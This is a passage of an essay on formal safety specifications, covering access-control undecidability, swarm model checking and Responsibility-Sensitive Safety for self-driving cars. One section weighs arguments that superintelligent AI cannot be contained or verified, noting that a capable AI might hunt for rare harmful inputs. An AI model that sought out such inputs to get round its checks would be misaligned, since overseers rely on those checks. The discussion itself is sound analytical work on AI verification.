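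Adaptation can also cause an accident. The operators at Moerdijk thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal during a start. Their adjustment was reasonable given what they knew, but it made the explosion worse. More freedom to improvise would not have helped them, because they misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

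The resilience view is right about rules that depend on foreseeing causes. Everyone at Moerdijk believed that the catalyst and ethylbenzene could not react, so nobody would have written a rule about that reaction. But a pressure limit would have covered it, because it applies whatever makes the pressure rise. The plant's control system could have enforced such a limit by automatically stopping the process during startup, but its designers had not set it up to do so.

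## Access rights in computers, where safety can be undecidable

On a shared computer, the safety rules are permissions, which users change by creating files, sharing them and letting other people manage them. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether such changes could eventually give a user a particular permission.

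### Permissions that users rewrite

The model represents the computer's state as a matrix with a row for every subject (a user or running program) and a column for every object (such as a file). Subjects also count as objects, so each has both a row and a column. Each cell lists the rights, such as "own" or "read", that one subject has over one object.

Users change the matrix with commands that the designer wrote in advance. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops and cannot check that a right is absent. Commands can come in any order, since nobody knows what users will do next.

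A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, leaks that right. "This right never leaks" is a safety property, so a program watching the matrix would detect any leak. It is much harder to tell in advance that no leak will ever happen.

By this definition, an owner who shares a file also leaks a right, which is usually harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest that, before sharing a file, the owner enter the new right in a copy of the matrix, delete every trusted subject (including the owner) from it, and check whether the right can leak further.

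Suppose Ann owns a payroll file and is thinking of letting Ben read it, but does not want Cy to see it. Their system has two commands:

- HIRE(x, y): enter "assistant" in y's cell for x.
- INHERIT(x, y, f): if x can read f and y is x's assistant, enter "read" in y's cell for f.

With Ann deleted and Ben's new right entered, the matrix is:

| | Ben | Cy | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben** | | | read |
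| **Cy** | | | |

Each command is safe without the other. HIRE never enters "read". INHERIT alone can never run, because nobody is an assistant. But if the system has both, Ben can hire Cy, and Cy then inherits the right to read the payroll:

| | Ben | Cy | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben** | | | read |
| **Cy** | assistant | | read |

Changing the first condition of INHERIT from "x can read f" to "x owns f" stops the leak. Once Ann is removed from the matrix, no cell contains "own", and neither command adds it. The absence of "own" is therefore an invariant, so INHERIT can never run.

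### Why no algorithm works for every system

The proof relies on a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each with one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A typical rule is "in state q, reading X, write Y, change to state p and move one cell left". Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it ever halts. If such an algorithm existed, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite of the prediction.

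Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, held by the subject under the head. The last subject also has a right called "end" over itself.
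4. Each rule becomes a command. For the rule above, the command checks that s owns s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives s the right p over itself.
5. If the head moves right past the last cell, a command creates a new subject and moves "end" to it.

Here is their example, a tape containing W, X, Y and Z, with the head on the second cell:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
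|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | | |
| **s₂** | | X, q | own | |
| **s₃** | | | Y | own |
| **s₄** | | | | Z, end |

After the rule runs, s₁ has W and p over itself, and s₂ has only Y.

The matrix always contains exactly one right that stands for a state, and at most one of the machine's rules applies at a time. So at most one command can run at any moment, and the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right for the halting state leaks exactly when the machine halts. Therefore, an algorithm that decided safety for every system could also decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

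Safety is decidable when no command creates subjects or objects, a restriction that reflects the limited memory of real computers. The number of possible matrices is then finite, so a computer can in principle search them all. But even three users, one file and three kinds of right allow 2³⁶ matrices, or about 69 billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that this restricted problem is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for solving it. Forbidding deletion instead, so that rights can only accumulate, leaves safety undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

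### Systems that can be proved safe

The theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe, as was done for Ann's payroll with the invariant. Tripunitara and Li give another example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file that nobody can read, and the only command that enters "read" requires a user who already has it, so "read" can never appear, no matter how many files and subjects users create.

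Harrison and colleagues compared their result to the fact that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. A test called LR(k) can still show that many grammars are unambiguous, including those of most programming languages, though a grammar that fails the test may also be unambiguous. The researchers looked for an equally useful test for access rights but did not find one.

They did find an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. In such a system, a command that creates a subject cannot also give it rights, so every new subject starts with no rights, and one such subject is as useful as many for causing a leak. As a result, with g kinds of right, S subjects and O objects, the shortest route to a state from which the right can leak takes at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 steps. Both commands in Ann's system perform a single operation, so her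 test needs to consider at most 3 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 37 steps.

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in this proof, which several textbooks had reproduced. Harrison and colleagues had ignored deletions, but under their definition a user who loses a right and then regains it has caused a leak. The corrected proof allows somewhat longer routes in some cases, but the problem remains decidable. Tripunitara and Li also argue that a system should count as unsafe only if a right appears in a cell that initially lacked it. Safety is undecidable under that definition too.

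Single-operation systems are too limited for most purposes. They cannot create a file and record its owner in one step, so they cannot represent ordinary file ownership.

The take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder introduced in 1976, is more useful. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, reports that the time needed to decide safety in this model grows only in proportion to the system's size. Every system in the model uses the same four rules. A subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any of the other's rights, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can pass any of its own rights to the other. Any subject can also create new objects, with any rights over them it chooses, and can give up its own rights.

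Rights can also flow opposite to the direction the rules suggest. Suppose Ben can read the payroll and has "take" over Cy, who has no rights over Ben. Cy creates a mailbox and holds "take" and "grant" over it. Ben takes "grant" over the mailbox from Cy and uses it to give the mailbox the right to read the payroll. Cy then takes that right from the mailbox. If every subject is a user willing to cooperate, a user can obtain a right exactly when a chain of "take" and "grant" rights, in either direction, links that user to someone who has it. A computer can check for such chains quickly.

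The designer gives up a lot in exchange, because they can change only the starting permissions, not the rules. For instance, the designer cannot require two managers to approve a request or make people lose a right when they pass it on.

### Extending the argument to AI

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it is still easy to check whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines.

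Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T and then harms people. If T is harmless, the new program does harm exactly when T halts. An algorithm that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem. They concluded that no algorithm could reliably contain a superintelligent AI.

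I think the proof is sound but the conclusion is too strong. The proof is about an algorithm that must judge every possible program correctly, and a developer does not need one. As with LR(k), a developer can use a test that approves some safe programs and rejects all others, and can design systems to pass it. Guaranteed safe AI takes this approach. The halting argument also does not apply to a neural network that makes a single pass over an input of fixed length, because such a network always stops. The argument becomes relevant when the network runs in a loop with growing memory, or writes and runs other programs.

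Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues instead that verification is possible but takes too long. Yao describes an AI system whose inputs are the possible values of m true-or-false variables, and which behaves safely on an input exactly when a given logical formula is true for it. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and a single unsafe input makes the error rate at least 1 in 2ᵐ. Checking that the error rate is below a threshold smaller than 1 in 2ᵐ is therefore as hard as checking that a formula is always true. That problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a counterexample, once found, is easy to check.

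Yao also concludes that verification requires exponential time, but this does not follow. Many computer scientists used to assume something similar, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an AI-generated proof. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, whose core algorithm an AI model found without human input. The Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as roughly n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

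The undecidability results and the proofs about single-operation systems, take-grant and coNP-completeness do not depend on the hypothesis. But Harrison and colleagues made a similar prediction about their single-operation problem, which is NP-complete if the commands can vary as well as the matrix. They called it "almost certainly of exponential time complexity". That expectation has lost its main support, though whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is still open. The refutation makes no practical difference yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

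A more serious problem is that Yao applies the argument to required error rates such as one in a billion, but the proof works only for rates below 1 in 2ᵐ. One in a billion meets that condition only when m, the number of variables, is 29 or less, and a computer could then test every input, since there are at most 2²⁹, or about 540 million. Testing three billion random inputs without a failure would also give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

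Yao also claims that robustly safe neural networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one. In the proof, Yao assumes that a network's safety margin varies continuously with its weights. But then a network with margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change to its weights, so if one such network exists, the safe networks have more than zero measure.

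Yao's best argument is that average error rates are the wrong measure, because a capable AI may search for the rare inputs that cause harm. Ann has the same problem with Ben. If leaks are rare, she might test a million random sequences of commands and find none, but Ben can choose his commands deliberately and needs only one sequence that works.

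## Swarms and large populations, where the property belongs to the whole

The requirement "at most 30% of the devices are infected" is true or false of a whole network, so no single device can satisfy or violate it. A leaked permission, by contrast, appears in one cell of a matrix, where an auditor can point to it. NASA faced requirements on a whole system in the early 2000s, when it studied a mission of a thousand small spacecraft.

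### A thousand spacecraft among the asteroids

The Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS) was a concept for surveying the asteroid belt with about 1,000 spacecraft of roughly a kilogram each. A craft that small can carry only one instrument, so the spacecraft would have to cooperate to study an asteroid. In *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, Hinchey, Rash and colleagues describe a swarm in which about 80% of the craft would be workers, each with an instrument such as a magnetometer or an X-ray sensor. Leaders would choose the asteroids and direct the workers, and messengers would relay communications. Radio signals can take more than 40 minutes to travel to the craft and back, so the swarm would have to make its own decisions.

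Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues explain in *Formal Methods for Autonomic and Swarm-based Systems* why testing could not cover this design. Some errors occur only when messages arrive in a particular order, and, as with other concurrent programs, tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible runs. The craft would also learn during the mission, so their behaviour could change after the tests.

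The researchers instead tried to specify the leaders in four formal languages:

| Language | What it expressed well | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) | Messages between craft, and errors of timing | Probabilities |
| Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems (WSCCS) | The probability and priority of each action | A memory for goals |
| Unity Logic | The conditions under which a step may occur | Abstract ideas such as mission goals |
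| X-Machines | A memory holding goals and a picture of the surroundings | A good way to predict behaviour |

Rouff and colleagues thought WSCCS had the most potential for dealing with emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that is not specified in the parts. From the frequencies of a single leader's actions, they calculated that a swarm of leaders would communicate and reason much more often than it processed data. But the calculation multiplies the leaders' frequencies together as if each leader chose independently, so it doesn't capture any behaviour that emerges from their interaction.

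Hinchey and colleagues later joined the four languages as separate views of one system, with cross-references between them. They ran out of money and time before they could merge the languages more tightly.

### Checking every state

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and either confirms a property or returns a trace that violates it. This is difficult when there are many states. Each leader in the ANTS model is communicating, reasoning or processing, so n leaders have 3ⁿ combinations of states. If leaders in the same state are interchangeable, the checker only has to track how many leaders are in each state, which leaves (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 possibilities.

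| Leaders | Combinations of states | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 231 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | 501,501 |

Robots that move through space are harder to check, because their positions matter too. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports one setting in which the checker needed 2 search-tree nodes for one robot and 18 for two. For three robots, it still had no answer after a minute and 12,721 nodes. Checking must also account for robots that fail only partly. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a swarm that coped well when robots failed completely, but a robot whose wheels alone had failed held the whole swarm in place.

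Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used counts to check five robots that move storage platforms around a public cloakroom. One requirement was that no robot ever enters a zone of 85 by 185 centimetres around the fire exit. The model checker found a trace that violated this requirement at step 11. In 200-second trials with real robots, a robot was in the zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds in the most realistic simulation.

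The violation is unsurprising, since the robots wandered at random and had no rule about the exit. The agreement between the model checker and the simulations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built the model from the simulations' averages, so the five trials with real robots were the only independent test.

### Replacing individuals with fractions

For very large populations, researchers can track the fraction of the population in each state instead of counting individuals. This is called the mean-field or fluid approximation. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi, 2017) illustrates it with a worm spreading through N computers. Each infected computer contacts others at random, so the rate of new infections is proportional to the number of healthy computers times the number of infected ones, divided by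 N.

Suppose that each infected device sends out the worm twice an hour on average and recovers at a rate of 1.6 per hour, after which it can catch the worm again. If x is the infected fraction, then

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x) − 1.6x = 2x(0.2 − x)

The fraction rises when it is below 20% and falls when it is above, so it settles at 20%. Under the equation, it never exceeds 30% if it starts low. From 1%, for example, it climbs towards 20% and never passes it.

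The infected fraction in a real network fluctuates around this curve. The typical size of the fluctuations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In this model it is approximately √(0.8/N), which is 0.20 for 20 devices and 0.009 for 10,000. With 20 devices, an ordinary fluctuation can therefore raise the infected fraction from 20% to 40%.

For 20 devices we can calculate the answer exactly. The number of infected devices changes by one at a time, and when i devices are infected, a recovery is rᵢ = 16/(20 − i) times as likely to come next as an infection. If one device is infected at the start, the probability that the number reaches seven, which is more than 30%, before the worm dies out is

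1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂r₃r₄r₅r₆) ≈ 18%

If four devices are infected at the start, the probability is 59%. The large-population answer is thus badly wrong for a small office network.

With 10,000 devices, 30% is about 11 typical fluctuations above the average. If 100 devices are infected at the start, the network would take something like 10²⁸ hours to exceed 30%, far longer than the age of the universe. But it would almost certainly exceed 30% eventually, because the worm takes even longer to die out. So "the infected fraction never exceeds 30%" is literally false for this network, although it is true in the limit. "The infected fraction doesn't exceed 30% within a century" is true for every practical purpose.

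*Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (2015) states that the theorem behind the approximation holds for any finite period, not for all time. *Fluid Model Checking* (2012) adds that the known error bounds depend on the length of the period and are very loose. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore check only properties with a deadline, and they add corrections for populations of finite size.

Whether a single device gets infected remains random however large the network is. In a large network where the infected share is steady at 20%, a healthy device catches the worm at a rate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per hour, so it has a 33% chance of infection in the next hour. For a hospital with one critical machine, that figure matters more than the 20%.

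### Sampling, space and refinement

Statistical model checking runs a simulation many times and estimates a probability or an average from the results. According to *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026), the number of runs depends on the confidence and precision required, not on the number of states. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes at most about 9,600 runs, whether the network has 20 devices or 10,000, though each run takes longer in the larger network. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated economy of firms, banks and households. The software added runs until its estimates of unemployment and growth were precise enough, which took between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs. Exploratory studies often use 50 or 100. The method is much weaker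 for rare disasters. If a crash happens in one run in a million, 14,000 runs have only a 1.4% chance of including one.

Spatial logics add statements about where things are. *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, a report by Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues from a 2014 working group at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, gives the example of an evacuation in which phones pass directions to the nearest exit from one person to the next. People without directions are marked in red. The operator "A surrounded by B" is true at a point in an A region if every way out of that region passes through B. No point satisfies "false", so "not red, surrounded by false" means that the region without red has no way out and therefore covers the whole map. The full requirement is that every trace eventually reaches such a state. This is a liveness property with no deadline, so it holds even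 if the last person gets directions too late to escape. The group thought that the logic would need further operators to express a more useful requirement, such as a high probability of reaching 90% of people within a fixed time.

In the Event-B method, a designer starts with a simple model and its invariants, then adds detail through a series of refinements, proving that each one is consistent with the model before it. In an Event-B model of air traffic near an airport, the aircraft react to wind, exchange information and try out new strategies. An aircraft adopts a new strategy at random, waits, and returns to the old one if its neighbourhood is worse off. One invariant is that any two aircraft stay a minimum distance apart. The software generated 115 proof obligations and proved 109 of them automatically, and people completed the other 6 by hand. The strategies only match listed events,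 such as a crosswind, with listed responses, so the proofs do not cover an aircraft that invents a new manoeuvre.

Proving properties of a specification matters as much as writing it in formal notation. In *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics*, Darra and Niazi (2025) use the formal language Z to describe robots that assemble into a shape, but they prove nothing about the specification. Their text gives the robots' world coordinates from −32 to 32, but the formal version sets both limits to −32, which shrinks the world to a single point. The specification also counts the shape as complete once every robot has joined, even if there are too few robots to fill it. Trying to prove that the robots can form a shape of a given size would probably have exposed both mistakes.

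### What has been solved since 2014

The Dagstuhl report lists the main obstacles to verifying complex adaptive systems, including the number of states, unknown structure, agents that join or leave, verifying a system while it runs, and deriving global properties from local ones. Counting, fractions and sampling have made the number of states easier to handle, at least for systems whose parts are alike or easy to simulate.

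Researchers have also made progress on joining separately verified parts. Furbach, Clorius and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)*, study machines that keep working when they lose their network connection. In their example, a warehouse protocol covers a transport vehicle, a forklift and a door, and a factory protocol covers the same vehicle and an assembly robot. Designers can write the two protocols separately and join them at the vehicle. The combined system keeps eventual fidelity, meaning that once every message has reached every machine, they all agree on one history that the protocol allows. The researchers' algorithm works out which messages each machine must receive without constructing the combined protocol, which can be exponentially larger than its parts.

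Eventual fidelity concerns records and doesn't guarantee physical safety. If two forklifts answer the same request, the machines will eventually agree to ignore the second delivery in their logs, but the second forklift will already have driven across the floor. A rule against collisions has to hold even before the machines agree, so it needs a separate proof.

Verification during operation now works on real aircraft, with some gaps. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors with no central controller. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked. The researchers ordered all eight drones to the same point, and they stopped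 without colliding.

On average, however, each drone received only about 60% of the expected messages. Each drone broadcasts eight times in four seconds, so if losses were independent, one drone would miss all eight messages from another about once in 1,500 such periods. As with backup engines, assuming independence is optimistic, because a congested radio channel can lose many messages in a row. In later flights, some messages also took more than two seconds to arrive. The drones' processors could in theory handle 3,968 aircraft, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail with far fewer.

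Researchers can sometimes prove a property for an unknown number of agents. They look for a cutoff, a group size large enough that if the property holds up to that size, it also holds for every larger group. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a technique for finding cutoffs, though one may not exist. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also leaves the number of agents open, for example to check that two agents never enter a restricted area together. Both require the designer to describe the kinds of agent in advance. Unknown structure remains the hardest item on the list because all these methods need a model or a simulator of the parts.

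### Parts that learn new rules

The infected devices change state, but the rules for doing so are fixed. All the methods above can handle parts like these, as well as parts that choose among known rules, because the current choice can be included in the state. For instance, the firms in the simulated economy switch among five ways of forecasting demand, depending on which has worked best recently.

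A language model with fixed weights is also a fixed rule, though nobody can write it out in a readable form. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) put one into Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. One agent out of roughly 320 used the language model to judge which neighbours were similar. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds instead of 2, and statistical tests found no change in the share of contented agents. This is weak evidence that language models are harmless in such systems, because a single agent could hardly affect the total and the researchers had already excluded two smaller models that misjudged neighbours or got stuck.

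A simulation can include parts that learn new rules, but its results apply only to the learning algorithm and surroundings simulated. The ANTS craft, for example, would have learned from asteroids that nobody had yet seen. A check like the drones' is more promising, because it could work with any learned controller if the box covered everywhere the motors could physically take the drone. The boxes in the experiment were smaller, because the software projected each drone's current velocity forward with an allowance for error.

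Even a small adaptation by one part of a system can invalidate a result, as the worm example shows. Bortolussi and colleagues model new versions of the worm by letting patched computers lose their immunity at a constant rate, but in their model every version spreads at the same rate. If the worm's author in the earlier example raises the infection rate from 2 to 2.4, the infected fraction settles at 1 − 1.6/2.4, or 33%. A network of 10,000 devices would then be above the 30% limit almost all the time.

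## Road traffic, where safe driving was written as a formula

The traffic-light rule "never both green" does not mention cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a specification for the cars themselves. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and called their proposal Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalizes five rules:

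1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

For each kind of road situation, RSS turns these rules into a condition and a proper response. The condition depends only on current positions and speeds, so a car can check it at any moment. The proper response is what the car must do once the condition fails, usually braking. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this lets a car answer a question about future safety by checking its present situation.

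### How far to stay behind

Suppose the car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes time to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that time. Then it brakes until it stops. The minimum safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision.

Let v be the rear car's speed and w the front car's. Let ρ be the response time and a the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. Let b be the braking the rear car is sure to achieve, and B the front car's hardest braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops.

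- During the response time, the rear car covers vρ at its original speed and another ½aρ² from accelerating.
- Its speed is now v + aρ, so it covers a further (v + aρ)²/2b while braking.
- The front car moves forward w²/2B before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more room.

The minimum distance is therefore

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here it is for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s² by the front car:

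| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at original speed during response | 30 m | 30 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 1 m | 1 m |
| Braking from 32 m/s | 128 m | 64 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | −56 m | −56 m |
| **Minimum distance** | **about 103 m** | **about 39 m** |

When both cars brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs the 39 m gap only because it takes one second to respond.

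The calculation compares only the positions where the cars stop, but the cars must also not touch before then. If the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car, then once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the front car brakes less hard, the formula can give too small a minimum gap. Suppose the rear car responds at once and brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, while the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. The formula gives a minimum of about 6 m, but the gap shrinks by 12.5 m before the speeds match. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for this case in a variant of the formula.

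*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions between cars driving one behind another. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine decisions with continuous motion.

### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

RSS has a similar formula for the distance between cars side by side. A situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were in line, the rear car must brake. If they were alongside each other, any car drifting towards the other must stop drifting.

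Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, no cars collide. The proof is by induction, as with the traffic lights. Two cars can collide only after their situation has become dangerous. Just before it became dangerous, one of the two distances was still safe, and a safe distance is by definition large enough for the proper response to prevent contact.

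The proof treats each pair of cars separately, so it covers any number of cars. A car with five others around it works out five limits on its acceleration and follows the strictest. This works only because proper responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

Junctions and roundabouts need further definitions that give one route priority over another. A green light gives a car priority but does not permit it to hit a car stuck in the junction. Hasuo notes that every type of situation needs its own rule and proof, and that the number of types is huge.

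He recommends using RSS as a supervisor. A complicated controller, such as a neural network, drives the car as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. Nobody then has to prove anything about the complicated controller, at least in situations that an RSS rule covers.

The theorem requires human drivers to comply too. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a system that would apply mild braking in human-driven cars to keep them within RSS. It estimates, based on what existing sensors can detect rather than on a trial, that this would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. Drivers who wanted full control could switch the system off.

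### What the proof leaves to judgment

Someone has to choose the numbers in the formula. Suppose a designer assumes braking of 8 m/s² and sets a gap of 39 m, but worn tyres limit the rear car to 4 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car is travelling about 19 m/s (69 km/h) faster than the car in front when it hits it.

The rule is useless if it assumes the worst about everything. If the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example would be 159 m with the rear car braking at a moderate 4 m/s², and every driver would have to treat the car ahead as a stationary obstacle. Even ordinarily cautious assumptions greatly reduce how many cars a road can carry. A lane of five-metre cars at 30 m/s carries about 2,470 cars an hour at gaps of 39 m, but only about 1,000 at gaps of 103 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values the rule assumes. *Sensors, Safety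 Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) study cars that send some of their computing to a remote server, which adds a variable delay to the response time. In the 103 m example, each extra tenth of a second adds about 5 m to the minimum distance. Their system therefore checks the RSS condition with the longer response time. If the condition fails but would hold with the car's own computer, the car prepares to switch back to it.

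RSS also assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, observe that a car cannot be sure of obeying the first rule if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this by having at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. This helps less if a single cause, such as heavy rain, can affect them together.

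The hardest choice is what to assume about other road users. IEEE, an engineering association, began work on a standard for these assumptions, led by an engineer from Intel, which then owned Mobileye. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Intel contributed RSS as a starting point. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about how other road users move. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

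*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses recorded traffic to set "reasonably foreseeable" limits for four driving situations, based on how often each behaviour occurs. The method is sensible, but it requires deciding how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it. If cars ignore events rarer than one in a million, a large enough fleet will still encounter them.

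### Blame instead of harm

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring that a car never be in a collision, but no car in traffic can guarantee this. A car on a busy motorway may have others ahead, behind and on both sides, and it cannot escape if one of them steers into it. They note that a car can avoid such positions only by staying parked.

RSS instead requires that a car never cause a collision. It draws on the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS works like a contract: each car must meet its own obligations and may assume that others will meet theirs. After a crash, an investigator can check who failed to respond properly. Hasuo adds that this would clarify the limits of manufacturers' liability, and that uncertainty about liability was holding back automated driving.

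However, a car can satisfy RSS and still kill someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light. An approaching car has a green light, so it may keep to its normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A specification that counted harm might require the car to slow down, which would delay its passengers a little at every crossing.

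The fifth rule narrows this gap between blame and harm. If another road user breaks the rules, the car must brake or swerve to avoid a collision, if it can do so without breaching its obligations to anyone else. Like the siren at the chemical plant, this rule applies only after a breach. It doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a collision, because the car calculates its manoeuvre as if the other road user will carry on as before, and a frightened pedestrian may change course.

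George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* that RSS assigns responsibility without explicitly considering causation. They instead measure how much one road user's action reduces another's safe options, compared with what would have happened if the first had behaved as expected. For example, if a cut-in leaves a driver with 20 safe options instead of 80, the score is (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75. The measure still needs a definition of expected behaviour, which they suggest RSS could provide, so it adds to RSS more than it replaces it.

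### Other drivers learn

Long gaps encourage other drivers to cut in. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of a 103 m gap, it leaves about 49 m in front of the car behind. The car behind needs almost a minute to regain the other 54 m by driving 1 m/s slower than the traffic, and in heavy traffic someone else may cut in before then.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that just over half the drivers it studied strictly followed a safety-distance rule, and most of the others broke it only slightly. It analysed more than 14 million data points recorded by cars from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company.

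Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used Waymo recordings to test whether drivers treat automated cars differently. They compared 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo cars and 9.57 m for the others. The difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds.

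This is good evidence that drivers cut in more tightly in front of Waymo cars, but weaker evidence that they are exploiting the cars. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the extra room Waymo cars leave may affect the gaps that drivers accept. The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under 5 m, were rarer in front of Waymo cars (9% against 14%). Drivers cutting in were also typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was usually widening.

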